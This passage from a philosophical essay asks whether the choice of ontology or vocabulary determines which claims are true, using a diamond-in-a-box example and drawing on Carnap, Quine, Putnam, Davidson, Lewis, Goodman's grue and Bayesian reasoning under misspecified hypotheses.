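Wentworth also denied that Bayesians have to judge sentences one at a time. In the approach associated with the physicist E. T. Jaynes, every probability has the form P(A | M), where M is a model that determines what the symbols in A mean. For blurry categories, a Bayesian can use a cluster model, which groups similar things and calculates the probability that a new one belongs to a group. Another commenter, tailcalled, doubted that this would recover human categories unless somebody chose the right features in advance. Stones, for example, fall into different groups depending on whether one sorts them by crystal structure or by origin.

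According to Ngo, a claim sometimes has no right interpretation. Suppose a friend predicts that humanity will be extinct in a hundred years, but has never considered whether humanity would count as extinct if people had engineered themselves into a new species or uploaded their minds to computers. Ngo argued that there is then no fact about whether the prediction covers those cases.

Wentworth would treat the meaning of the prediction as a latent variable, and he saw no reason why complete knowledge of the physical world should settle every latent variable. In his example, a simple model of a gas, the particles' velocities follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance proportional to the temperature T. Someone who knows every velocity has nothing else to measure in this model, but can still only estimate T. With n velocity components, the relative uncertainty is about √(2/n),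 which is 10% for 200 components and less than one part in 10^11 for a gas of 10^22 particles, but never zero.

The example shows that the mathematics permits uncertainty that no evidence could remove. It's less clear what such uncertainty means when it is about a friend's words. If someone has a credence of 0.7 that the prediction covers uploaded minds, nothing could show whether that estimate was good.

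Ngo gave a numerical version of the objection in a later review of his own essay. Suppose Wentworth expresses the vagueness of "sphere" by giving "the Earth is a sphere" a credence between 0.8 and 0.9. If he is certain that all points on a sphere's surface are equally far from its centre, the laws of probability require him to give a credence of at least 0.8 to the absurd claim that this is true of the Earth.

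This calculation works only if "sphere" has the same meaning in both premises. Suppose Wentworth gives a credence of 0.85 to a loose meaning that allows for mountains and 0.15 to the exact geometrical one. "The Earth is a sphere" is then true only on the loose meaning, and the statement about equal distances is true only on the exact one, so the premises have credences of 0.85 and 0.15. When two premises together entail a conclusion, the credence in the conclusion must be at least the sum of the premises' credences minus one, which here is zero. Wentworth can therefore reject the conclusion. The drawback is that a theorem of geometry gets a credence of only 0.15 when "sphere" has its everyday meaning, which seems acceptable because people also use the word for things that are only roughly round.

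### Demski's partial defence of fuzzy truth

Demski thought fuzzy logic was a step in the right direction, though not exactly right. His main argument concerns reasoners that want to discuss the truth of their own beliefs in the language they think in. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent language with ordinary true-or-false logic can't define its own truth if it can refer to its own sentences. The standard example is "This sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false.

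If truth values can be numbers, the liar sentence's value v has to satisfy v = 1 − v, so v = 1/2. Adding 1/2 as a third value isn't enough, because "This sentence is either false or half true" can't consistently have any of the three. Demski favours allowing every number from 0 to 1 as a truth value and requiring predicates about truth to vary continuously. A self-referential sentence then corresponds to a continuous function f from this interval to itself, and a consistent value is one where f(v) = v. Such a value always exists, because the graph of f has to meet the line y = x somewhere.

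The drawback is that no sentence in the language can mean exactly "this sentence is less than fully true", since that would require a jump at v = 1. A steep but continuous function, such as f(v) = min(1, 10(1 − v)), can be used instead, and the consistent value is then 10/11. Demski conceded that words such as "every" can bring the jumps back, and that the philosopher Hartry Field's fix for this is complicated.

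Wentworth agreed that self-reference calls for something like fuzzy values. But "there is a diamond in that box" isn't about its own truth, so the argument from self-reference gives no direct reason to put that claim's truth on a scale. Demski connects self-reference to ordinary claims through Field's proposal that truth is a vague concept, like baldness. We may not know how much hair a bald man can have, but anyone who calls Jeff bald must also call Sid bald if Sid has less hair. Demski suggests that fuzzy values record this kind of ranking and that each context sets its own threshold.

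However, no single ranking can produce the answers about the nail file and the zirconia, because the file must rank above the zirconia as a case of diamond to satisfy the cook and below it to satisfy the stage manager. Demski accepted that context also works in other ways and hoped to model those indirectly.

### Agreement about claims, disagreement about models

Ngo and Wentworth disagree more about logic than about the box example. Both think a sentence has definite content only relative to a larger model, which includes what the speaker is trying to do. In ordinary cases, a single question such as "do you want a stone, or anything with diamond in it?" is often enough to settle the content. The commenter localdeity argued that people need to remove only the vagueness that could affect a decision. Demski replied that speakers often have no more precise idea to offer. This is true of the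 border between adamantane and diamond, but a jeweller's decisions don't depend on where that border lies.

A claim can be true even if the model needed to determine what it means contains errors. A customer who thinks diamonds are frozen water can still be right that there is a diamond in the box. Once the claim's meaning is settled, what's in the box determines whether it's true.

The remaining dispute is over whether a model as a whole has a degree of truth. The philosopher Karl Popper tried to define one. By his definition, a theory is closer to the truth than a rival if it has more true consequences without more false ones, or fewer false ones without fewer true ones. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, by this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another, because a false theory with a true consequence that its rival lacks also has a false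 consequence that its rival lacks. For example, the theory that the Earth is a smooth sphere correctly implies that a ship can sail west and return from the east, which the flat theory doesn't. But the spherical theory also implies "a ship can do this and there are no mountains", which is false and which the flat theory doesn't imply.

Machine learning researchers instead measure a model's average error on a dataset. This gives definite numbers, but Ngo notes that they depend heavily on which data the researchers choose.

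### Traders in place of theories

In *Towards a Formal Scientific Epistemology* (2026), Ngo looked for a better measure in Garrabrant induction (logical induction). He had criticized it in his earlier essay for assigning credences to propositions, but now thought it also provided something like degrees of truth for models.

Garrabrant induction works like a betting market on mathematical statements. A ticket for a statement pays one dollar if somebody eventually proves it, and the ticket's price serves as the market's credence. The traders are computer programs that run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The procedure gradually adds traders from a list of all such programs and gives each some starting money. Those that bet well grow richer and have more influence on prices.

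Ngo imagines traders in the same market betting on observations of the world. Each trader plays the role of a scientific theory, and its wealth is a rough measure of its truth. A trader can specialize in one subject, as a theory of tides does. Several traders can be right at once, whereas a Bayesian usually assumes that exactly one hypothesis is true. New traders keep arriving, just as scientists keep inventing new theories.

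Some traders make money without modelling anything. Suppose a ticket that pays a dollar if A is true costs 40 cents, and a ticket that pays a dollar if "A or B" is true costs 30. A trader can sell the first and buy the second, keeping 10 cents. If A is true, the dollar the trader receives covers the dollar they owe. If A is false, they owe nothing. The trader profits either way, without needing an opinion about A or B.

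Ngo lists other mismatches. Scientists give a new theory some credit for explaining old observations, but traders earn nothing from questions the market has already settled. A theory with one mistake can keep most of its reputation after somebody corrects it, while a corrected program enters the market as a new trader. He suggests letting traders donate to or invest in one another.

The hardest problem is that theories don't compete for truth the way traders compete for wealth. If a mostly true theory's money is split equally among ten slightly different versions of it, each version is still mostly true but has a tenth of the wealth. A trader that agrees with the market about everything earns nothing, even if the market is right. One commenter added that the original construction works with almost any division of its budget among traders, so a trader's share may be a poor guide to its merits.

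Ngo tentatively suggests instead interpreting a model's degree of truth as how much people should trust it over habit, intuition and tradition when they act. This avoids the competition between similar models, but it makes a model's degree of truth depend on the action. An astronomer can rely on the spherical-Earth model for most calculations, while a skier looking for a slope would do better to ask a local.

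## Whether the facts depend on the choice of ontology

The thesis that an ontology determines which claims a model can express is different from the thesis that it determines which claims are true. A model may deserve trust for some purposes and not for others, but concluding from this that the facts themselves depend on which model people choose confuses the two theses.

The sparkle model, which merges diamond and cubic zirconia, illustrates the first thesis. Someone with only that model couldn't claim that the box holds a diamond. A model that distinguishes all six states would let them make the claim, but it wouldn't change what is in the box.

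If a claim is treated as a set of states, a model can represent it if and only if the set is a union of the model's cells, and the claim is true if and only if the set includes the actual state. Only the first condition depends on the cells. In this case, the choice of ontology affects which claims the model can represent but not which claims are true, so the first kind of dependence can't entail the second.

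This doesn't refute the second thesis, because the example starts from a list of six states. Someone who thinks ontologies decide what is true will reply that the list already belongs to one ontology. They still need a further argument, because limits on what a model can express don't provide one.

Changes in wording don't show that the facts depend on the choice of ontology either. When the FTC dropped "natural" from its definition in 2018, "this factory-grown stone is a diamond" became true by the FTC's standard. The stone hadn't changed, but the sentence now expressed a different claim. The philosopher Donald Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, calls it a "pedestrian and familiar fact" that the truth of a sentence depends on its language.

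### Questions inside and outside a framework

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, in *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950), thought that many disputes about what exists confuse two kinds of question. To talk about a new kind of entity, people need what he called a "linguistic framework", a set of rules for forming and testing sentences about such entities. They introduce a general term, such as "number", and variables that range over the entities, so that they can say "there is a number such that...".

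People can then ask internal questions, which they answer by the framework's rules. Carnap's examples include whether there is a white piece of paper on his desk. Whether there is a diamond in that box is also an internal question, and someone can answer it by opening the box and testing the stone. An external question is about the framework as a whole, such as whether there are really any things at all. Carnap argued that calling something real, in the scientific sense, means saying that it has a place in the system of things, so it makes no sense to ask whether the system itself is real. The only sensible question left is whether to use the language of things. That is a practical decision that depends on how simple and efficient the language is, which is a matter of degree.

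Observations can still influence the decision. Carnap mentions reports from séances that a ball had moved out of a sealed box. He thought that if observers confirmed these reports beyond reasonable doubt, it might be advisable to use four spatial coordinates instead of three. With a fourth dimension, a ball could leave a sealed box without passing through its walls, much as someone can lift a coin out of a circle drawn on a table without crossing the line.

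On this account, adopting the language of things supplies rules for checking whether there is a diamond in the box, but observation, not the choice of language, settles the answer. Commentators disagree about whether Carnap meant anything stronger. *Carnap's Metaontology* contrasts a reading of him as a language pluralist with a reading of him as a relativist. For a pluralist, a sentence can be true in one framework and false in another because it means something different in each, whereas for a relativist, truth itself depends on the framework. *Carnapian frameworks* (Broughton 2021) reports that Matti Eklund takes a framework to be just a natural language, such as English. If that is right, an internal question is just a question asked in English, and it depends on a framework only in the familiar way that any sentence depends on its language.

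Quine (1951), in *On Carnap's Views on Ontology*, objected that the contrast between the two kinds of question rests on a trivial feature of notation, namely whether a question concerns everything that one style of variable ranges over or only part of it. Suppose a jeweller keeps one spreadsheet for stones and another for boxes. "Are there any stones?" then concerns a whole spreadsheet. If she merges the two and adds a column for kind, the same question concerns only some of the rows, just as "Are there any scratched stones?" does, although the merger has not changed what exists.

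Quine added that Carnap could give up this contrast and rely on a different one, between analytic sentences, which are true by meaning alone, and synthetic ones, whose truth also depends on the world. Within the framework of numbers, "there are numbers" follows trivially from "five is a number", while establishing that "there are black swans" requires observation. But Quine rejected this distinction too. He held that experience tests science as a whole, so revising the basic categories and revising an ordinary hypothesis differ only in degree. He would accept that choosing an ontology is choosing a convenient scheme only if the same were true of choosing any scientific hypothesis.

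Philosophers still disagree about this exchange. *Carnap's internal and external questions* (Bird 2003) argues that the criticisms leave Carnap's central points untouched. *Carnap and Quine on Ontology and Categories* (Morris 2023) defends Quine's reading of the external questions, but not his claim that the corresponding internal questions have trivial, analytic answers.

The heated box example seems to support Quine, because the four-cell model made bad predictions in the furnace and adding a variable for whether a stone burns improved them. Carnap could say that the improvement made a new way of speaking advisable, and Quine could say that it was evidence for two kinds of stone. No observation distinguishes these descriptions. Carnap's account is more persuasive when a choice makes no difference to any prediction. In the dispute about whether numbers exist, he couldn't think of any evidence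 that both sides would accept as relevant.

### Three objects or seven

Hilary Putnam based a well-known example on the sort of miniature world he had discussed with Carnap when they worked on inductive logic in the early 1950s. In *Realism with a Human Face*, Putnam (1990) asks how many objects there are in a world with three individuals, x₁, x₂ and x₃. The obvious answer is three, but some Polish logicians accept mereology, Stanisław Leśniewski's theory of parts and wholes, in which any two things have a sum that is also an object. They would add x₁ + x₂, x₁ + x₃, x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + x₂ + x₃, which makes seven. On their count, n individuals without parts give 2^n − 1 objects.

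If we treat a diamond and a cardboard box as individuals without parts, there are two objects in one version and three in the other. The third object consists of the diamond and the box together. The versions agree about some sentences and disagree about others:

| Sentence, with a diamond in the box | Without sums | With sums |
|---|---|---|
| There is a diamond in the box | True | True |
| The diamond is the only thing in the box | True | True |
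| There are exactly two objects | True | False |
| Some object is part diamond and part cardboard | False | True |

The second sentence is true in both versions because the extra object has the box as a part, so it isn't inside the box. If the owner adds another stone, the versions will also differ on the contents, because in the version that includes sums, the two stones and their sum will make three things in the box.

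Putnam doesn't think people can choose whatever count they like, because once someone has explained how they use "object", the number of objects is not a matter of convention. He rejects the question of how many objects there *really* are, apart from any such explanation. A realist might reply that people slice up a single world in different ways, like dough. Putnam responds by asking what the parts of the dough are, and argues that anyone who lists all seven has already adopted the Polish version.

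We can translate between the versions. "There are exactly 2^n − 1 objects" in the version with sums becomes "there are exactly n objects" in the version without them. "Some object is part diamond and part cardboard" becomes "one object is diamond and another is cardboard". In the other direction, "object" becomes "object without parts". Under these translations, the two versions distinguish exactly the same states, unlike the sparkle model, which lacks a claim that a finer model can express.

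Putnam invents a Professor Antipode, who accepts that such translations work but insists that sums don't exist. He understands talk of his nose and of the Eiffel Tower, but thinks it crazy to say there is an object made of both. For him, the version with sums is at best a useful pretence. Quine similarly argued that if mathematicians can translate all talk of numbers into talk of sets, they have no reason to believe in numbers as well as sets. But Putnam points out that a translation that works in both directions doesn't show which objects to give up. Professor Antipode can still prefer the version with fewer objects, but having fewer objects is a reason to use a version and may not be evidence that it is true.

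Putnam's controversial claim is that the two counts can both be true although they seem incompatible, and that a difference in meaning doesn't explain how. An obvious objection is that "there are exactly two objects" and "there are exactly three" contradict each other if "object" means the same in both versions, and don't conflict at all if it means different things. Putnam replies that the notion of meaning isn't precise enough to decide between these. He lists seven positions on how a sentence about sums relates to its translation, including that they are logically equivalent and that they have the same truth value but different meanings, and holds that there is no fact about which position is correct. This avoids the objection, but if there is no fact about whether the meanings differ, there is also no fact about whether the two counts conflict.

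When he gave the example, Putnam defended a view he called internal realism, which connects truth with what people could justify in good enough conditions. For "there is a chair in my study", good conditions would include being in the study, sober, with the lights on. He later abandoned internal realism but, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, never accepted that there is a uniquely correct, mind-independent representation of objects and their properties.

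### How different another scheme could be

Some writers have claimed that outlooks can differ far more than two versions that anyone can translate into each other. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn wrote that scientists in different traditions live in different worlds, and the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf held that English and the Native American language Hopi contain different metaphysics. Davidson argued that the idea of a wholly different conceptual scheme makes no sense, and he noticed that both Kuhn and Whorf described the supposedly alien outlook in ordinary English.

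Davidson first identifies a scheme with a set of languages that people can translate into one another. A wholly different scheme would then be a language with no significant range of sentences that we could translate into ours. The usual suggestion is that it would still count as a language because it organizes or fits reality or experience. Davidson objects that organizing requires several things to organize. A person can organize the shirts and shoes in a closet, but would be baffled if told to leave those alone and organize the closet itself. A language that organized the same items as ours would have to pick out those items, and so would be much like ours.

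As for fitting, a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true, in Davidson's view. A wholly different scheme would therefore be one that is largely true but that we can't translate. Here he relies on Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to imply, for every sentence s, a statement of the form

s is true if and only if p,

where p translates s into the language of the theory. Davidson concludes that we don't understand truth in a language independently of translation, so we can't make sense of a language that is largely true but untranslatable.

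This last step seems unjustified. A four-year-old can't translate a textbook on crystals into any language she knows, but what it says about diamond may still be true. Davidson discusses a case in which we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asks how we could tell that the Saturnians were really translating. This question about evidence supports his more careful conclusion that we could never be in a position to judge that someone's concepts are radically different from ours, but it doesn't show that nobody has such concepts.

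Davidson also considers partial differences. Suppose a ketch sails by and a companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but differ in where the smaller one stands.) Either he has mistaken the ketch for a yawl, or he uses "yawl" differently than we do. We decide by assuming that he is right about most things, since we couldn't interpret him otherwise. A trader who calls a zirconia a diamond might likewise have misidentified the stone, or might use "diamond" for anything that sparkles. Davidson holds that no general principle or evidence can force us to attribute such a difference to someone's beliefs rather than their concepts. But further questions would often make one explanation much simpler. If the trader takes the word back on learning that the stone is zirconium oxide, she was probably wrong about the stone. If she already knew that, she probably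 means something else by "diamond".

Davidson accepts partial differences in what people can say, such as when one language has a predicate that nothing in another language matches. He explains that we can recognize such a gap because the two languages have enough objects in common for us to describe it. A chemist who has a term for handedness can explain what a colleague without the term is missing, because both are talking about the same carvone molecules. His argument therefore does not refute the first thesis, that an ontology limits which claims a model can make. The shared objects that make such gaps intelligible do not support the second thesis.

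The two ways of counting are a harder case, because both count the diamond and the box, but only one also counts their sum. Putnam accuses Davidson of assuming that an interpreter has only one home language. If that language doesn't count sums as objects, the interpreter would have to call "some object is part diamond and part cardboard" meaningless, because ordinary translators wouldn't accept "one object is diamond and another is cardboard" as what it means. Yet anyone can quickly learn to use the sentence. Putnam thinks that one person can be at home in several schemes. Chess players seem to do this when they count 32 pieces and also count them as one chess set.

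### Whether "exists" has a best meaning

Philosophers who argue about whether there are diamonds or only simples (things without parts) arranged diamond-wise may mean different things by "there are". The American philosopher Eli Hirsch used the term "quantifier variance" for the idea that "there exists" could have many meanings, none of them better than the rest. A nihilist who says "there is no diamond in the box" and a jeweller who says "there is" could then both speak truly. Sider compares this diagnosis to a dispute over whether geese live by "the bank", where one person means a riverbank and the other a financial institution. In the dispute over diamonds, however, the ambiguous expression would have to be the quantifier, "there is", since both sides agree on what would count as a diamond.

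Hirsch's own view is less even-handed than this suggests. Sider classes him with those who think that both philosophers mean the same thing by "there exist tables", and that anyone can tell whether it is true by reflecting on how English works. On this view, the jeweller is right and the nihilist is wrong, because English speakers say that there are tables and diamonds. The nihilist's sentences would be true in the language of an imaginary community that used "exists" his way. Both communities would speak truly, but two philosophers arguing in English don't automatically belong to different communities.

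Sider replies that the existence of alternative meanings matters little because they are so easy to find. A meaning for "there exists" should at least preserve logical inferences, so that "something is a philosopher" follows from "John is a philosopher". Sider imagines a person whose beliefs are consistent and cover every question, but who thinks that the moon is made of green cheese. If we let every sentence mean "according to this person, ...", all the usual inferences still work, because the person believes every logical consequence of their beliefs. If the person also believed that every closed box holds a diamond, "there is a diamond in that box" would be true in this language even when the box was empty, but nobody would conclude from this that facts about boxes depend on a choice of quantifier.

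Sider therefore thinks the real question is whether one of these meanings matches the structure of the world better than the others ("carves nature at the joints"). If one does, philosophers can ask whether diamonds exist in that sense. He considers that question as substantive as whether there is extraterrestrial life.

The idea of matching the world's structure comes from the American philosopher David Lewis, who applied it to properties. Van Fraassen (1997) explains in *Putnam's Paradox* that Lewis held that classes are real and that some are natural while others are arbitrary. If a jeweller buys five stones, they form 2^5 = 32 classes, counting the empty one. The class of diamonds among them is fairly natural, because its members resemble one another in ways that affect how they behave. The class containing the second and fifth stones the jeweller bought probably isn't natural.

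Lewis used this distinction to answer another argument of Putnam's. If a theory is consistent and the world contains enough things, some assignment of classes to the theory's words will make it true. For example, if the box holds only a zirconia, "There is a diamond in that box" is still true if "diamond" refers to a class that includes this zirconia. If no assignment were better than any other, even a hopeless theory would count as true. Lewis replied that words refer to natural classes as far as their use allows, which rules out assignments chosen only to make a theory true.

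Naturalness comes in degrees, and "box" is much less natural than "diamond" because boxes have little in common except their shape and use. But a claim about a box can be just as true as one about carbon. Lewis and Sider hold that some vocabularies describe the world's structure better than others, but this doesn't make claims in the other vocabularies false. Even if a nihilist persuaded Sider that the best meaning of "exists" excludes diamonds, the jeweller's sentence would still be true as long as English used a different meaning.

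It is hard to see how anyone could discover the best meaning. Sider says that philosophers choose between these positions somewhat as scientists do, by simplicity and fit with other theories. He acknowledges the worry that the main positions all seem consistent and compatible with the evidence, leaving only these criteria for choosing between them. Physics, mathematics and everyday theories all use quantifiers, which gives a realist some reason to think that quantifiers match something in the world. But a physicist's equations work equally well whether or not the sum of a diamond and a box is an object. Nobody has proposed an experiment for sums comparable to heating diamond and zirconia in a furnace, which can provide evidence that they are different kinds.

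### Diamonds as patterns that support prediction

Some philosophers of science prefer to decide what exists by what improves prediction. They build on "Real Patterns", a 1991 paper by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His main example was the Game of Life, a computer simulation on a grid of cells. At each step, a fixed rule switches every cell on or off depending on its neighbours. Some groups of lit cells, called gliders, keep their shape as they travel, although a glider soon contains none of the cells it started with.

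Recording a 1,000 by 1,000 grid cell by cell takes a million bits. If the grid is empty except for one glider, about 24 bits are enough to record the glider's position, heading and stage in its cycle. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so anyone who knows these facts can predict that it will be 100 cells further along in 400 steps, provided it doesn't hit anything. Someone who ignored gliders would have to apply the rule to the cells 400 times.

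The reduction is far greater for a diamond. Describing the positions and velocities of the 10^22 atoms in a one-carat stone takes 6 × 10^22 numbers. Predicting how the stone will fall from a table usually requires only its mass, its shape, and 12 numbers for its position, orientation and how both are changing.

Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, asks what is in a sealed box of fluid, a few centimetres across. A theory of atoms describes about 10^24 particles in empty space. Fluid dynamics describes a continuous substance with a density, pressure and temperature at each point. He rejects three common ways of relating them:

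- One is to treat the theories as separate, each valid in its own domain. But physicists have derived much of fluid dynamics from the behaviour of atoms, so the two can't be unconnected.
- Another is to say that the fluid is the sum of the atoms. Wallace objects that a sum of scattered points isn't continuous, and that such sums play no apparent part in the derivations. In the clearest ones he knows, the fluid corresponds to the large-scale, slowly varying part of how the particles are distributed.
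- The last is to call the fluid a convenient fiction. By that reasoning atoms are fictions too, because they depend on deeper physics, and so are the scientists who study them.

Wallace instead adopts what he calls Dennett's Criterion. A large-scale object is a pattern in the smaller things, and it is real if theories that include it are useful, above all in explaining and predicting reliably. Ladyman's *Patterns All The Way Up* applies the idea to everything, including the smallest things, and proposes replacing Quine's criterion of commitment with "to be is to be a real pattern".

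People don't decide whether 12 numbers are enough to predict how a stone falls, so calling a pattern "useful" doesn't imply that diamonds exist only because people have a use for them. People do decide which predictions they care about, and this affects how much a pattern matters to them. While the diamond lies on a table across the room from the box, treating their sum as one object saves no effort, because each part must still be predicted separately. Once the diamond is in the closed box, a courier can track both as one parcel. The pattern approach thus gives a reason to recognize some sums and ignore others, which neither of Putnam's versions did. It doesn't determine how much a pattern must help before it counts as an object, and Wallace agrees that it leaves some metaphysical questions open, including what it means to say that there *are* patterns.

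Ladyman adds a requirement that helps keep the approach from admitting too much: a real object should be detectable in several independent ways. Without it, the approach might seem to admit "thing that sparkles", which is also a useful category, since the sparkle model predicted its own readings perfectly at room temperature. Physicists and chemists accepted atoms once very different methods gave matching values for the number of atoms in a given amount of a substance. Diamond has a distinctive density, hardness and crystal structure, and it burns. Knowing only that something sparkles tells us little about any of these properties.

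### Classifications that cut across one another

More than one classification may still meet this requirement. The British philosopher John Dupré argues that there are many ways of sorting things into kinds, which often cut across one another, and that several of them are equally real. For example, botanists long placed onions and garlic in the lily family, but a cook or a gardener has good reasons to keep them apart from lilies. Dupré sees no reason why only the botanist's kinds should count.

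Gemstones are another example. Suppose a dealer has a mined diamond, a laboratory-grown diamond, a mined sapphire and a laboratory-grown sapphire. Sorting them by composition puts the two diamonds together, which helps predict which stones will burn. Sorting them by origin puts the two mined stones together, which helps predict which will sell for more than their near-identical counterparts. Neither classification is coarser than the other, because each separates stones that the other groups together.

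This is a serious problem for anyone who expects nature to supply a single correct list of kinds at the level of diamonds and boxes. Lewis's theory can partly accommodate it, because several classes can be fairly natural, and he reserved perfect naturalness for properties like mass and charge. Ladyman accepts that scientific classifications cut across one another, but he denies that the sciences give separate, incompatible pictures of the world. He points out that the sciences share the chemical elements and the basic physical quantities, and that fields such as biochemistry connect them.

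Having many classifications also doesn't make the facts depend on which one people choose. The common refinement of composition and origin has four cells, one for each stone, and can represent every claim that either classification can. "This stone is carbon" and "this stone came from a factory" can both be true of the same stone, and neither claim changes when the dealer sorts her stock the other way.

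Some scientific models appear to contradict each other. Ladyman's example is an iron bar, which engineers can model as continuous and physicists as a lattice of separate atoms. Similarly, an engineer calculating how a diamond will bend treats it as solid throughout, while a crystallographer measures the gaps between its atoms. If each states the scale of their description, they can agree that the diamond has no detectable gaps at a thousandth of a millimetre and has regularly spaced gaps at a ten-millionth.

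## How an ontology shapes probability and learning

How people divide up the possibilities can change how likely they think each one is, even when they have learned nothing new. Suppose a woman knows nothing about what is in a box, so she gives every possibility on her list equal credence. If the list is {diamond, no diamond}, a diamond gets 1/2. If it is {diamond, zirconia, empty}, a diamond gets 1/3. If she replaces zirconia with ten separate imitations, a diamond gets 1/12.

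Equal shares are the simplest result of the principle of maximum entropy. The principle selects the probability assignment with the highest entropy, −Σ p log p, among those that fit what a person knows. This spreads probability as evenly as the information allows. Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, show how much the resulting probabilities depend on vocabulary. If the only term is "colorful", an object has a 1/2 chance of being colorful. If the terms are "red", "blue" and "green", and "colorful" means at least one of these, the chance is 7/8, because the object is colourless in only one of the eight combinations of yes and no.

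The problem remains even when some information is available. Suppose someone learns only that half of all birds fly. With the terms "bird" and "flies", maximum entropy gives an animal a 1/2 chance of being a bird. With the terms "bird" and "flying bird", there are three possible cases instead of four, and the chance is 2/3.

### What it costs to ignore the vocabulary

Critics had often faulted maximum entropy because its answers depend on how a problem is represented. Halpern and Koller asked whether any other rule could avoid this dependence. They call a translation between representations faithful if one claim follows from another after the translation exactly when it did before. They call a rule representation independent if its answers stay the same under every faithful translation.

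They proved that such a rule, given only facts that don't mention probabilities, can conclude only that a claim is certain, that it is impossible, or that its probability lies somewhere between 0 and 1. Someone who knows only that the box holds a stone therefore can't use the rule to get a useful probability that it holds a diamond.

To see why, suppose the rule, given no information, assigns "diamond" a probability α between 0 and 1 when the list is {diamond, no diamond}. Translating "diamond" as "mined diamond" and "no diamond" as "anything else" is faithful, so a mined diamond must also get α. By the same reasoning, so must a laboratory-grown diamond. But translating "diamond" as "mined or laboratory-grown diamond" is faithful too, so the two together must get α. No stone is both, so α = α + α, which is true only if α is zero.

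With probabilistic information, some representation-independent rules go beyond logic, but nobody would want to use the one that Halpern and Koller construct. It only turns "the probability is at least 1/4" into "the probability is at least 1/3". They also proved that no representation-independent rule can assume by default that unrelated matters are independent. Given a probability for a diamond in the box and another for rain tomorrow, such a rule couldn't simply multiply them to get the probability of both.

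Halpern and Koller take these results to support the view that a choice of vocabulary carries information about the world. But they hesitate to accept this view fully, because two robots with different sensors, neither of which has taken a reading yet, shouldn't have different expectations about the distance to a tree just because their vocabularies differ. They propose requiring answers to stay the same only under reasonable translations between vocabularies. A reasonable translation might turn "colorful" into "red, blue or green", but not "red" into "sparrow".

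They also show that if two vocabularies start with matching probabilities, updating both on the same fact keeps them matching. The woman with the three-item list can therefore agree with someone who uses the two-item list by giving a diamond a probability of 1/2 and dividing the other half between zirconia and an empty box. Neither list gives her a reason to prefer these probabilities to equal thirds, or the reverse. To choose between them, she would need to know something about boxes, such as how often they contain diamonds.

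### Green and grue

Two vocabularies can draw the same distinctions and still lead a learner to different predictions. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with the invented word "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before a time t, say midnight tonight, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue.

Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so past cases seem to support "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green". But the two generalizations imply different colors for an emerald dug up tomorrow.

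Suppose a learner has seen 98 emeralds, all green, and predicts the next one using Laplace's rule of succession. If all n cases so far have had a property, the rule gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next case will have it too, so the learner expects tomorrow's emerald to be green with probability 99/100. A second learner, who uses the same rule but classifies emeralds as grue or not, expects tomorrow's emerald to be grue, and therefore blue, with probability 99/100.

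Goodman introduced the word "bleen" to answer the natural objection that the definition of "grue" includes a date and that of "green" doesn't. "Bleen" applies to blue things examined before t and to green things not examined before t. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", so they would need a date to define "green" but not "grue".

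Someone who knows whether an emerald has been examined before t can convert "grue" into "green" or "blue", just as someone who knows whose turn it is in Othello can convert "mine" into "black" or "white". With the date added, the two vocabularies therefore have the same cells and can represent the same claims. They differ in which features a learner treats as staying the same from one case to the next.

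Goodman proposed that people should extend to new cases the predicates with a good record of past use in predictions, which he called entrenched. This favours "green", but it makes the choice depend on the history of a language. On Lewis's account of natural properties, green things resemble one another and grue things don't. Even if that is true, a learner who started with "grue" would need some way to find it out. Waiting until tomorrow would show whether emeralds are green or grue, but it wouldn't rule out versions of "grue" with later dates.

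### A stone missing from the list

Jewellers have made a similar mistake with an ordinary predicate. A thermal tester presses a heated tip against a stone and measures how fast heat flows into the stone. Diamond conducts heat much better than zirconia, so for years "passes the test" was a good guide to "is a diamond". In the late 1990s, gem-quality moissanite (silicon carbide) came onto the market, and it also conducts heat well enough to pass.

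The following figures are invented. A jeweller thinks a stone must be either diamond or zirconia, and gives each a credence of 1/2. A diamond passes the tester with probability 0.95 and a zirconia with probability 0.02. The stone passes, and by Bayes' rule her credence in diamond becomes

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.979.

If it passes again, and the two results are independent given the kind of stone, her credence rises to 0.9996, even though the stone is moissanite.

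Her arithmetic and her figures for the tester are correct, and the equal shares did not cause the error. If she had started with 1/3 for diamond and 2/3 for zirconia, two passes would still have taken her to 0.999. More evidence usually corrects a poor starting credence in a possibility on the list, but here each further pass makes her more confident of the wrong answer.

The statistician Robert Berk proved a general result about such cases in 1966. Suppose that independent observations keep coming from the same source, and none of the learner's hypotheses describes that source correctly. Under certain technical conditions, the learner's credence concentrates on the hypothesis or hypotheses closest to the truth. The distance here is relative entropy,

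D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)),

where p(x) is the real probability of outcome x and q(x) is the probability that a hypothesis gives it. If moissanite passes 95% of the time, as diamond does, its distance from diamond is zero as far as the tester is concerned, so the readings contain no sign of trouble.

In other cases there are signs that no hypothesis on the list fits, but credences alone don't reveal them. Suppose a stone passes exactly half the time. Each pass multiplies the jeweller's odds on diamond by 0.95/0.02 = 47.5, and each failure divides them by 0.98/0.05 = 19.6. After ten passes and ten failures, she gives odds of about 7,000 to 1 on diamond, even though a real diamond has only about a 1 in 93 million chance of passing exactly ten tests out of twenty. The odds favour diamond because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses on her list, and zirconia fits the results even worse.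 To notice that neither fits, she has to check separately whether results like these are at all likely for a diamond.

If the stone passed about 43.5% of the time, diamond and zirconia would be equally far from the truth. Her credence would then swing forever between near certainty of one and near certainty of the other.

### Unawareness and probability zero

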